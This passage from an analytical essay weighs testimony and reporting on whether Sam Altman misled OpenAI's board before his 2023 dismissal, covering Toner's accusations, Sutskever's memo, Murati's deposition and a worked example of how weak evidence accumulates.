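In 2024 Toner was the only person who had made the accusation under her own name. Hartree pointed out that the anonymous sources might have been Toner and McCauley. He called the evidence equivocal and, if anything, slightly favourable to Altman, partly because Satya Nadella and the new directors had continued to support Altman. Their support is weak evidence of innocence, because Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake, as Hartree acknowledged, and people may keep a successful chief executive even if they think he has misled someone.

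McCauley has since agreed in her deposition that one of the incidents behind the dismissal was Altman's misrepresentation that she had said Toner "should obviously leave the board". TechCrunch, reporting on her testimony, wrote that Altman lied to another director about her intentions. The evidence is now stronger than it was in 2024, because McCauley is best placed to know whether she said it.

She has less direct knowledge of what Altman told the other director, which the directors pieced together afterwards by comparing notes on their separate conversations with him. A full account from the director who took the call, or the notes themselves, would help show whether Altman invented or exaggerated McCauley's opinion.

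Toner also testified about an earlier attempt to remove a director, in April 2023, when Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he seemed to need to step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product called Poe that gave users access to several companies' AI models. But the directors had already agreed to draw the line at close involvement with a company training its own advanced models, which Quora wasn't doing. When Toner objected, Brockman gave another reason, that D'Angelo was causing communication problems inside OpenAI by being both a customer and a director.

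Altman agreed to talk to D'Angelo about the communication problem. Toner said she later found out that he had never tried to solve it, and had told D'Angelo that the only thing he disliked about Poe was its use of Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman had been looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had become a more active director. This is only her account, and Altman did raise the matter openly with the whole board. But if it is right, Altman had tried to remove another outside director six months before he tried to remove her, and the reasons changed when someone questioned them.

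### Y Combinator

Toner also argued that Altman's behaviour at OpenAI "isn't a new problem". She said he was "actually fired from his previous job at Y Combinator", the startup investment firm he had run, and that people had hushed it up. Her source was probably a November 2023 Washington Post article in which three anonymous people said Altman had been "asked to leave".

Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham publicly contradicted her. He wrote that Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI for several years. When OpenAI announced that it would have a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as chief executive, Graham's co-founder Jessica Livingston told Altman that if he was going to work full-time at OpenAI, Y Combinator should find someone else. Altman agreed. Graham said they would have been just as happy if Altman had stayed and let someone else run OpenAI.

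Hartree judged Toner's claim false, and a big mistake in the circumstances. Graham had already told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that "fired" was the wrong word, and a simple web search would have turned that up. Some of Hartree's readers disagreed. One wrote that "agreeing to be fired is still being fired". Another called Graham's clarification logic-chopping, because Altman had received an ultimatum, had not given up OpenAI and had then lost the other job.

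The readers have a point about the word "fired", but the Y Combinator example still doesn't support Toner's argument. She brought it up to show that Altman had a history of deceiving the people he worked with. In Graham's account, Altman left because he could not do two full-time jobs, and nobody accused him of dishonesty.

Toner's other example from Altman's past was Loopt, his first startup, where senior employees reportedly asked the board twice to fire him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". This accusation does bear on his candor, but it came from anonymous people more than ten years after the events, and Loopt's board kept him. Toner qualified the Loopt claim with "apparently", but did not qualify her claim about Y Combinator.

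The Y Combinator remark shows that Toner could be careless with other people's reporting. She had no first-hand knowledge of how Altman left the firm, but she was on OpenAI's board during the events in her four examples, so her mistake is weak evidence that she misremembered them. Still, she was publicly accusing someone of dishonesty, and she repeated a damaging claim that she could easily have checked. That is a good reason to want confirmation whenever she relies on what others told her.

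### Altman's answers

On 29 May 2024, Altman said of the interview as a whole, "I respectfully, but very significantly disagree with her recollection of events". He did not say which events he remembered differently, and his explanation of the ChatGPT launch did not refute her main claim. Bret Taylor did not discuss any of the examples in his statement, which the host read at the end of the episode.

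Altman testified on 12 May 2026, "I was not trying to deceive the board", and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to the CNN report in Wang (2026), *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also said he was not aware of some of the specific accusations against him.

The cross-examination did little to test the examples, because Molo spent much of it on other people's opinions of Altman. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that when Molo put it to Altman that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that". After more than ten minutes of this, the judge wanted Molo to move on, according to Lopatto and Field. Other people's distrust of Altman doesn't establish whether he misquoted McCauley or what Kwon had said to him about the safety review.

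Altman denied that he meant to deceive anyone, but that left open the possibility that he had told the directors things that were wrong, or failed to tell them things they should have known. A misunderstanding could easily explain his silence about ChatGPT, if he thought the directors wouldn't care about a small release, and it could also explain the confusion over what Kwon had advised. It less convincingly explains what he said about McCauley, though people do sometimes hear agreement where there was none. It doesn't explain very well why the directors had to learn about the Startup Fund from D'Angelo's questions, since Altman obviously knew that the fund was in his name.

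## What did two senior executives tell the board?

Toner's examples mostly concerned what Altman had told the directors or kept from them. In the same interview, she said the board had been trying to fix these problems with better structures and procedures. Then, mostly in October 2023, two executives "suddenly started telling us about their own experiences with Sam", which she said they had not felt comfortable doing before.

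According to the transcript in Transformer, the executives said that they could not trust Altman and that he was creating a toxic atmosphere, and they used the phrase "psychological abuse". They did not think he was the right person to lead OpenAI to AGI, and saw no point in giving him feedback because they did not believe he would change. They also sent the directors screenshots and documents that Toner said showed him "lying and being manipulative in different situations". She added that both had since tried to "minimize what they told us".

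If the people who worked most closely with Altman did not believe what he said, the outside directors, who depended on him for information, had less reason to believe him. The staff's distrust would not by itself prove the candor charge, which was about his communications with the board, because a chief executive can mislead his staff and still be honest with his directors.

Toner did not name the executives. The New York Times had already identified them in March 2024 as Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, and both had issued denials.

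### What the denials denied

Anonymous sources told the Times that Murati had described a routine in which Altman charmed people by telling them what they wanted to hear, then undermined the credibility of anyone who still would not go along. She had also told directors about a private memo to Altman in which she had raised some of her concerns. Sutskever had gone to board members with similar complaints around the same time. Some directors feared that both would leave if nothing changed.

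When the article appeared, Murati and Sutskever still worked under Altman at OpenAI, so they had good reason to play down anything they had said against him.

Murati's lawyer, Marc Axelbaum, said it was "flat wrong" that she had approached the board to get Altman fired or had supported what the board did. "I never reached out to the board to give feedback about Sam," Murati wrote in a message to her team, which AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in full. She said that when individual directors asked her for feedback, she gave it, and that it was "all feedback Sam already knew". She said she still found the board's actions "perplexing" and had fought them "aggressively". In a public post, she accused the previous board of trying to "scapegoat" her.

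Murati denied starting the conversations, wanting Altman dismissed or backing the dismissal. She confirmed that she had talked to directors about him, and she did not suggest that what she told them was favourable. The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024), went further than she did. She had written that she was not responsible for the board's decision, which does not rule out that she influenced it.

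Sutskever's lawyer, Alex Weingarten, said only that claims that his client had approached the board were "categorically false". He did not deny that Sutskever had complained. The denial is strange because Sutskever sat on the board and had voted for the dismissal. Perhaps Weingarten meant that a director talking to other directors does not count as approaching the board. Ortutay and O'Brien report that Toner testified that Sutskever was the one who reached out. If he was, Weingarten's statement was misleading at best.

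The denials left one real contradiction. Toner said both executives had told the board that Altman was the wrong person to lead OpenAI to AGI, while Murati said she had never wanted him gone. Hartree concluded that one of the two women was not being candid, unless Toner meant another executive. He suggested that they publish the screenshots and notes. Neither did, but much of the material came out through Musk's lawsuit.

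### Sutskever's memo

Under oath on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said that he had talked to the three outside directors about Altman, and that D'Angelo, or perhaps all three, had then asked him for supporting screenshots. He included these in a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another.

Sutskever confirmed that this had been his view, and that he had told the outside directors so before sending them the memo. When Musk's lawyer, Molo, asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever replied, "Termination," according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He had sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".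 Sutskever also wrote a second memo, criticizing Greg Brockman, and sent it to the board.

This testimony establishes that Sutskever made serious written complaints about Altman's honesty before the dismissal. It also shows that he had largely made up his mind before he assembled the evidence. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but said that "planning" was the wrong word because removing him had not been feasible. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which he got after several directors left in 2023.

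Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) makes this sound more like a campaign, reporting that Sutskever told the jury on 11 May 2026 that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. But the same article says he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, which is all he had claimed in his deposition, and that he prepared the document at the board's request. He may have been collecting material long before anyone asked for it, or the reporters may have combined the two statements. Either way, the memo set out the case against Altman, and nobody had asked Sutskever to look for evidence in Altman's favor.

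### Where the evidence came from

Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, went through the memo with Sutskever in the deposition and asked how he knew what he had written. Very often, he had heard it from Murati. She had also supplied most of the screenshots, and possibly all of them. They included messages between Altman and Brockman, Murati's own review of Altman, and the evidence for the claim that Altman had misreported legal advice about a safety review. Eddy asked why Sutskever had not checked one of Murati's stories with the person it concerned. He said it had not occurred to him because "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me."

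Some of that information had passed through several people. The memo said that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for creating chaos and pitting people against each other. Sutskever got this from Murati, who got it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it, and Paul Graham's account of how Altman left Y Combinator contradicts it. The memo gave the outside directors a version of this story before newspapers printed one, which may help explain why Toner repeated it so confidently on the podcast. The memo also alleged that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. Sutskever got that from Murati too, and had not asked Brockman whether it was true.

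A section headed "Pitting People Against Each Other" used episodes from several years earlier. In one, Altman had supposedly set Murati against Daniela Amodei, and again Murati was the source. In another, Daniela's brother Dario had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever complained that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected these conditions, which may be bad management but isn't lying. Both Amodeis later left to found Anthropic.

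Sutskever had witnessed at least one alleged lie himself. He said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". Eddy asked whether he had perceived that as lying. Sutskever's lawyer objected, accused her of coming close to harassment and stopped the line of questioning before he answered. The question was fair, because a manager who gives two people incompatible assurances may be deceiving one of them, but he may also have changed his mind or be too eager to please whoever he is talking to.

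The memo suggested several people the directors might talk to, and named others who had been present at the events. One of them, Diane Yoon, had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman that the memo discussed under the heading "subtle retaliation". Sutskever had not spoken to her. He could not recall the directors discussing whether to interview the people he had named, and did not know whether anyone had followed up his suggestions. The directors were afraid that Altman would hear what they were doing and stop them. That is an understandable reason for not interviewing people, but it meant that they acted on accusations nobody had checked with the obvious witnesses.

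The agreement between the two executives is therefore weaker corroboration than it looks. The outside directors naturally gave weight to the fact that both the chief scientist and the chief technology officer distrusted Altman, but much of the evidence the chief scientist gave them had come from the chief technology officer.

Asked whether relying on secondhand knowledge had been a mistake, Sutskever partly conceded that it had. He said such knowledge could be very useful but was "an invitation for further investigation", and that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". But he did not withdraw the accusation, and when Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no.

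Sutskever also told Eddy that he had found Toner's October 2023 paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish. He had discussed her possible departure with Altman and, at least at one point, had supported it. So if Altman told colleagues that another director had turned against Toner, and he meant Sutskever, he was not making it up. Sutskever's answers do not rebut the accusation that Altman attributed such a view to McCauley.

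Eddy also asked about Toner's links to the family that runs Anthropic, through a funder she had once been associated with. Sutskever recalled that on the weekend after the dismissal, Anthropic had proposed to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, and that Toner had seemed more supportive of the idea than the other directors. Toner says his account is untrue, as Zvi noted in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*. Even if Sutskever remembered correctly, a proposal made after the dismissal is poor evidence of why the directors voted to remove Altman, and it has no bearing on how he treated his executives.

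### Sutskever's regret

Sutskever publicly apologized on 20 November 2023, writing, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," and adding that he had never intended to harm OpenAI. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported the apology that morning. Many people understandably took it as a sign that the case against Altman had collapsed.

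Sutskever's later testimony makes that reading hard to sustain. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way" about losing Altman. He told the jury that backing Altman's return was a "Hail Mary" to save the company, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*. His regret was about the dismissal's effect on OpenAI.

At the trial, Sutskever stood by his reasons for it. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that he said no grand goal is achievable in an "environment where executives don't have the correct information". He blamed his fellow directors for rushing, being inexperienced and accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good". This was somewhat unfair, since he was also a director and his memo was a large part of the basis for their decision.

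His public statements in between were much friendlier to Altman. When he left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident it would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" under the leadership of Altman, Brockman, Murati and Pachocki. Reuters reports that two years later he testified that Altman's conduct had not been conducive to any grand goal, including the creation of safe AGI. People are usually polite when they leave a job, and I would not be surprised by a warm farewell from anyone who still owned part of the company.

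That stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, and Sutskever had said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Musk's lawyers asked to treat him as a hostile witness because of the money, but the judge refused. Sutskever also runs a competing AI company and has been estranged from Altman since 2023, so he had reasons to favor either side. On balance, the stake makes his criticism of Altman more believable, because criticizing Altman could only hurt a company in which he had billions of dollars.

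### Murati's testimony

Jurors saw Murati's recorded deposition on 6 May 2026. She said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Khaleej Times reports that she also said he was sometimes deceptive with her and others, had pitted executives against one another and had undermined her in her job. Her account, which described her own experience of working for Altman, is close to the first page of Sutskever's memo.

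Murati had raised some of these complaints with Altman long before. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field describes a list of complaints dated 30 September 2022, which Murati apparently gave to Altman. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos, and that OpenAI tried to do everything at once because its priorities kept changing. She asked him to bring his concerns about her work to her, since she did not want to "find out from others".

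The list partly supports her claim that she told the directors only what Altman already knew. But the passages Field quotes are about confusion, pressure and going behind her back, and don't call him a liar. The screenshots she gave Sutskever went into a memo that did call him a liar.

Murati testified that she had nevertheless wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Her messages from the five days mostly support this. Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, she and Altman exchanged 78 texts. She told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you", and that she hoped Satya Nadella could "help undo this". Her signature was the first on the employees' letter.

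By signing it, she joined in the complaint that the directors had produced no evidence. Much of the written evidence they held had come from her, though they may have shown the staff none of it. She knew she had given screenshots to Sutskever, even if she did not know exactly how he had used them. Sutskever thought he had probably shown her the finished memo, but could not definitely remember doing so.

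Toner harshly criticised Murati in her own testimony, saying she had been "strikingly unsupportive" after the dismissal and "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced them. Toner said Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise that "she was the wind". Toner had lost her board seat partly because Murati would not speak up, so some bitterness is to be expected. But the documents support her main point, that Murati had contributed far more to the case against Altman than her colleagues could have guessed from her behaviour that week.

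It is harder to say what Murati wanted the directors to do. Sutskever testified that he and she had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", which is hard to reconcile with her lawyer's statement that the decision had "perplexed" her. She may have discussed the idea without agreeing to it, and wanted the board to restrain Altman but keep him. Or she may have favoured his removal in October and changed her mind in November, when she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Only the first explanation fits her denials comfortably.

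### Were the complaints accurate?

Sworn testimony from Sutskever and Murati broadly supports Toner's account of the October conversations. Sutskever said under oath that he complained about Altman, sent screenshots and wanted him dismissed, and Murati swore to much the same criticisms of Altman's conduct. Toner was also right that both had publicly played down their part. Her account is less well supported where she attributed the same view to both executives. Sutskever plainly believed that Altman should not lead OpenAI to AGI, but Murati's testimony suggests that she did not share that belief. Toner is still the main source for the phrase "psychological abuse".

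Altman may not have done everything the memo describes. The best-supported complaints are about things Murati or Sutskever experienced directly, such as his contradictory statements to different people. The stories about Y Combinator and Stripe were hearsay, and deserve very little weight unless somebody who was there confirms them.

Other people who worked with Altman disagree about him. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who spent two years at OpenAI, wrote that Altman was always nice to him but "lied to me on various occasions", and was worse to others. Hartree called this the most concerning statement he had found from anyone willing to be named. Irving's account did not depend on Murati's screenshots, but his post gave no incidents. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded to the publicity around Sutskever's deposition by defending Altman as "no more flawed than anyone".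 His good opinion of Altman doesn't establish what Altman said to Pachocki or Murati. The people named in the memo are best placed to settle the individual stories, but Sutskever never thought to ask them.

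## Can many small incidents justify a loss of trust?

Toner attributed the directors' loss of trust in Altman to repeated incidents rather than a single one. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* transcribes the podcast interview in which she said Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous sounding explanation". After years of this, she said, all four directors who dismissed him "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Under oath, she described "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", and Ortutay and O'Brien report that she tied the pattern to his honesty, candor and resistance to oversight.

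In The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, a podcast interview from 2025, Toner also denied having secrets "more shocking" than what she had already described, and said that what remained was "almost like boring detail". The former directors' case therefore depends on whether many small incidents can together justify distrust.

Toner never set the argument out formally, but it has roughly these steps:

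- Over several years, Altman repeatedly gave the directors wrong information, or none, about things it was their job to oversee.
- Any one of these incidents could have had an innocent explanation, but it is unlikely that all of them did.
- The directors therefore could not rely on what he told them.
- A board cannot oversee a company if it cannot rely on the chief executive, who is its main source of information.
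- So OpenAI needed a different chief executive.

Toner did not state the claim about likelihood, although the later steps of her argument depend on it. Sutskever reasoned the same way. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he wanted his memo to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence".

### How weak evidence adds up

A standard way to combine weak evidence is to start with the odds that a claim is true, then multiply them by how many times more likely each new piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method and are not estimates about Altman.

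Suppose that one chief executive in ten habitually misleads the board, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. The directors then discover an incident that is twice as likely with a chief executive who does this as with one who doesn't. The odds rise to 2 to 9, or about 18%, so he is still probably honest. Each further incident of the same strength doubles the odds again, if it is independent of the others.

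| Independent incidents | Odds that he habitually misleads | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| 4 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 5 | 32 to 9 | 78% |

After five incidents, the directors should think Altman probably misleads them, even though none of the five would have persuaded them alone. Someone who dismisses each incident before considering the next will not reach that conclusion.

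Hartree went through Toner's examples one at a time, but he also considered this point. He was "sympathetic" to the idea that a pattern needs no smoking gun, and said he would be much more so if there were plenty of solid evidence of "medium-grade misconduct". He found much of the evidence ambiguous. In terms of the example, he thought each incident was only slightly more likely to come from a misleading chief executive than from an honest one. If each were 1.2 times as likely, rather than twice as likely, five of them would raise the probability that the chief executive was misleading from 10% to just 22%.

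An honest chief executive would usually have an innocent explanation for such incidents, so the directors could not fairly treat a good explanation from Altman as further evidence that he was evasive. If an explanation is completely convincing, the incident is as likely with an honest chief executive as with an evasive one, and even a hundred like it would not be evidence against him. Toner's argument works only if Altman's explanations were possible but left some doubt each time, and outsiders have heard too few of them to judge whether they did.

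### Five incidents or two?

The larger problem is that the incidents may not be independent. If the five overlap so much that they provide only as much evidence as two independent incidents, the odds that Altman misleads the directors are 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%, and the directors should still think that he probably does not.

A bad relationship could easily produce several incidents. People who have fallen out tell each other less and put the worst interpretation on what they do hear. Altman campaigned to remove Toner, for example, when the directors were already discussing whether to dismiss him. Toner denied that the problem was "specific to the personalities on the board". Hartree thought personality differences probably did not explain most of the breakdown, but he put the chance that they did at two in five, which is high enough to make the objection serious.

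Poor reporting habits are another possible common cause. If OpenAI had no routine for keeping its directors informed, that alone might explain why they didn't know about the launch of ChatGPT, the skipped safety review in India or the ownership of the Startup Fund. Nobody has published a rule on what Altman had to report. Without one, an honest chief executive might also have said nothing about a minor release, so his silence is weak evidence of dishonesty. Zilis says the board complained about ChatGPT, and this objection is weaker for anything that happened after that. It doesn't apply to false statements, such as misquoting a colleague, because those are wrong with or without a reporting rule.

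The directors' growing distrust may also have affected what they noticed. Hartree observed that the line between persuasion and manipulation is blurry, and that we are quicker to see manipulation in someone we are angry with. Sutskever's deposition contains a good example of how suspicion can make someone think they know something they don't. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, Sutskever answered that in hindsight he had not known, "But back then, I thought I knew it."

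A list of complaints also leaves out the occasions when Altman was candid. Suppose the chief executive in the example had also promptly told the board about ten awkward matters, and that a habitual misleader would have been 90% as likely as an honest person to do so each time. Those ten reports would lower the probability that the executive was a habitual misleader from 78% to about 55%. Altman must have told the directors many true and unwelcome things, but neither side has published a list of them.

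We shouldn't count the four directors' agreement as four separate judgments. Toner said they "talked it all over very intensively" for several weeks, so they must have influenced one another. The two executives' evidence also overlapped, because Sutskever got much of his from Murati.

The best reply is that the complaints came from people in different positions. The outside directors had concerns that did not come from the executives, such as the Startup Fund. Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year, and testified that he had not dealt with Toner or McCauley very often in 2023 before he raised his concerns with Toner. He probably did not get his doubts from them.

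Some of the complaints also date from before or after the quarrel. Murati testified that her problems with Altman continued after he returned to OpenAI, according to Robertson and colleagues. She said he was slow to make decisions, avoided controversial ones and told people what they wanted to hear. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him were gone by then, so their relationship with him can't have been the cause. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI before Toner joined the board, had also compiled notes on Altman. The New Yorker's reporters described his and Sutskever's documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei's notes should be treated with caution because he now runs OpenAI's main rival, and he and Sutskever may have been describing some of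 the same events.

These replies make it hard to believe that one quarrel or one bad habit explains all the complaints. But the complaints overlap too much to treat each as separate evidence. In the example, counting only three separate pieces of evidence would leave the directors close to even odds, and a reasonable person could reach either conclusion.

### Lying, misleading, omission and carelessness

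So far the example has asked only whether a chief executive "habitually misleads" his board. The incidents that Toner and McCauley described could involve four different kinds of conduct:

- **Lying** is saying something he believes to be false so that the directors will believe it. Altman lied if he told a director that McCauley wanted Toner gone and knew that she had never said so.
- **Misleading with true statements** is choosing accurate words for the false impression they will leave. A chief executive would do this if he told his directors that he held no equity, hoping they would conclude that he had no other interest in the company.
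- **Omission** is leaving out something the directors would want to know. The launch of ChatGPT and the ownership of the Startup Fund are the clearest cases.
- **Carelessness** is passing on something false that he believes, or forgetting to pass something on. If Altman misunderstood what OpenAI's general counsel had told him about a safety review, he was careless.

Being candid means being open and frank. A chief executive is not candid if he lies to his directors, misleads them with true statements or deliberately keeps things from them. If he repeats garbled legal advice in good faith, he is wrong, but he is still telling them what he thinks. Some carelessness is harder to classify. If he presents a guess as something he has checked, he lacks candor even if the guess turns out to be right, because he is hiding how little he knows.

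Because of the word "consistently", the charge requires only that Altman was sometimes not candid, and it could be true even if he never lied to the directors. Most people who read it in November 2023 probably took it as a polite way of calling him a liar, which is a narrower and more serious accusation.

Some complaints about Altman's leadership do not count toward the pattern because they don't concern his candor. Zilis testified that she was also worried about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. Robertson and colleagues quote her as saying that it "felt super out of left field". Her concern was about judgment and conflicts of interest, and it would add to the evidence that Altman misled people only if he concealed something about the deal.

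Carelessness is the biggest problem for the pattern argument, because a careless chief executive and a deceptive one can produce very similar incidents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70% of chief executives keep their boards properly informed, 20% are careless and 10% habitually mislead. Suppose too that each incident is twice as likely under a careless or misleading chief executive as under a reliable one. After five independent incidents, the probability that the chief executive is reliable falls to about 7%, while the probability that he is careless rises to 62% and the probability that he habitually misleads the board rises to 31%. The directors have learned that they shouldn't depend on him. They also have more reason to suspect deception than they did at the start, but carelessness is still twice as likely as deception, as it was before the incidents.

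To tell carelessness from deception, the directors would need evidence that fits one better than the other. Who benefited from the mistakes might be a clue, since a careless person's mistakes should sometimes work against him. The known ones mostly gave Altman more freedom, either to release a product without questions from the board or to get rid of a critic. This makes deception more likely, but perhaps not by much, because directors are unlikely to write down the times when their chief executive carelessly told them more than he needed to.

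### What a board needs to know

Toner and McCauley could reply that they did not have to prove what Altman intended. Toner said that a board that can't trust its chief executive's word is in a "completely unworkable" position, and this is true whether he is devious or just disorganised. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, Musk's paid expert on nonprofits, told jurors that a board can properly discharge a chief executive if it determines that he is not advancing the mission. That standard is much lower than a criminal court's, and it should be. Directors are deciding whom to depend on in future, and a chief executive is not entitled to keep the job just because nobody has proved he is a liar.

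This seems right, but intent still matters when a board chooses what to do. Simple rules can address carelessness. The directors could, for example, have required written notice of every launch and had the safety staff and the general counsel report to them directly. Such rules do less to restrain someone determined to get around them. In the podcast interview, Toner did not describe the procedures the board had tried to set up or say how Altman had responded to them. If he had evaded a clear rule, that would be much stronger evidence against him than another launch that nobody told the board about.

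Dismissing a chief executive also helps only if the next one is more reliable. Sutskever, who wanted Altman removed, testified in 2025 that the person who ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at handling power, and that the choice will be "a lot like choosing between different politicians". If he is right, the directors had more reason to suspect Altman from the start, but a replacement was also less likely to be much better.

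The appeal to reliability also supports only part of what the board announced in November 2023. The directors said they no longer had confidence in Altman, and a long run of bad information is enough to justify that, whatever caused it. But they also said he had not been consistently candid, and that charge required reason to believe he knew what he was keeping from them.

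## Why did the board give no specifics at the time?

By 17 November 2023 the four directors had a list of incidents and a 52-page memo that included screenshots. They published none of this when they dismissed Altman, and Toner gave no examples in public for another six months. The directors withheld details from different people at different times, and a reason that justified saying nothing the week before the dismissal may not have justified it the week after. Critics usually treat the whole period as a single silence with a single cause.

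Toner and Sutskever have given some of the explanations under their own names. Unnamed sources gave others to reporters, and a few are guesses by outsiders.

### Before the dismissal

Toner said in the podcast interview that the directors were sure that if Altman had "any inkling" of their plans, he would "pull out all the stops" to undermine the board before it could act. They therefore told "essentially almost no one in advance" apart from their legal team, according to the transcript in Transformer. Sutskever gave much the same reason under oath for keeping his memo from Altman.

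Transformer's *Book Review* quotes Keach Hagey's 2025 book about Altman and OpenAI, *The Optimist*, as saying that Sutskever "was terrified of what would happen if Altman found out".

This fear was reasonable, because the directors needed all four of their votes and Altman could have saved his job by changing one mind. Sutskever did change sides within three days, after colleagues began pleading with him. *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a December 2023 New York Times article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes how quickly Altman organised. On the call in which the directors dismissed him, he promised to support an interim chief executive. He changed his mind within hours, and the next day more than two dozen supporters came to his house to lobby for his return. McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard from others that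 Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup," according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

Secrecy limited what the directors could check, as OpenAI's lawyers brought out when they questioned Toner. Robertson and colleagues report that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side of the story, looked at their personnel files, or asked Microsoft, other investors or customers for their views. If the directors had talked to Altman, they might have cleared up some of the incidents or caught him in another false statement.

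Even while keeping their plans secret, the directors could also have drafted a two-page account of their reasons and released it once Altman was gone. Toner said they had discussed the matter intensively for several weeks, and according to the Times article, they had been talking without his knowledge for months.

### "Legal reasons"

The day after the dismissal, O'Brien (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* that OpenAI had declined to say what Altman had been less than candid about. According to the Times article, the directors told about 15 OpenAI executives on a call that Friday afternoon that Altman had lied to the board, but said they could not elaborate for legal reasons.

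The same article says, without citing a source, that OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised the directors to limit what they said publicly. It doesn't explain what worried the lawyer, but defamation is an obvious possibility. Much of Sutskever's memo was secondhand, and Altman could have sued if the directors had accused him of something specific and got it wrong.

Fear of a lawsuit may explain why the announcement was short, but it doesn't explain why the directors included an accusation. A board that wants to avoid a lawsuit can say only that it has lost confidence in the chief executive. OpenAI's directors publicly questioned Altman's honesty, which exposed them to most of the legal risk of an accusation, and then withheld the facts that might have supported them.

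The directors' remarks to the executives were even odder. They told 15 angry people that Altman was a liar, which was surely riskier than saying he had not informed the board about ChatGPT before its release. The ChatGPT claim was narrow and easy to defend, and so far nobody has shown it to be false. At the trial, Sutskever complained of "legal advice that wasn't very good", and he may have meant this advice.

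Nadella got a different impression than the executives did. He phoned D'Angelo on the day of the dismissal and asked whether Altman had done anything nefarious. D'Angelo said "No" and otherwise spoke in generalities, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. D'Angelo may have meant only that Altman had committed no crime. But by the next day Nadella was confident that there had been no malfeasance, and he committed Microsoft to backing Altman. One or two examples of Altman's lack of candor might not have changed his mind, since he had Microsoft's investment to protect, but they would have given him something to weigh against it.

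In another statement that Sunday, quoted by Field, the directors said that Altman's behaviour and "lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. This was a little clearer than Friday's announcement, but it still described no incident that an employee could check.

### Protecting Murati

Hagey's reporting offered another explanation in 2025. According to Zvi's summary in *OpenAI #12*, the directors were counting on Mira Murati's support as interim chief executive and felt unable to reveal that much of their information had come from her. Al-Sibai writes in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey drew on dozens of interviews with insiders. No director has given this explanation on the record in the accounts published so far, though Toner's testimony supports part of it.

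Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. In Toner's view, Murati failed to see, "either willfully or not", that she had a pivotal role in legitimizing it. Murati was waiting for the directors to justify the dismissal, but they needed her to vouch for it. They could have broken the deadlock by naming her as a source without her consent, but that would have been a shabby way to treat someone who had confided in them, and she might have lost her job if Altman came back, as he did.

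Toner said in the podcast interview that employees had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were "really afraid of what might happen to them". OpenAI has not accepted that description of him, but if the directors believed it, they had good reason to hide who had talked to them.

Zvi pointed out that protecting Murati did not explain why the board kept its case from Murati herself. When Nadella phoned her on Friday to ask why Altman was out, she had no answer. Her texts to Altman show that the directors had explained themselves to her by early Monday. But on Saturday she had joined Altman's supporters at his house and told the board that she could no longer be interim chief executive. If the directors gave her their full reasons only after that, they waited until she could no longer help them. Robertson and colleagues report that she still maintained under oath that the board "wasn't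 transparent" about the dismissal.

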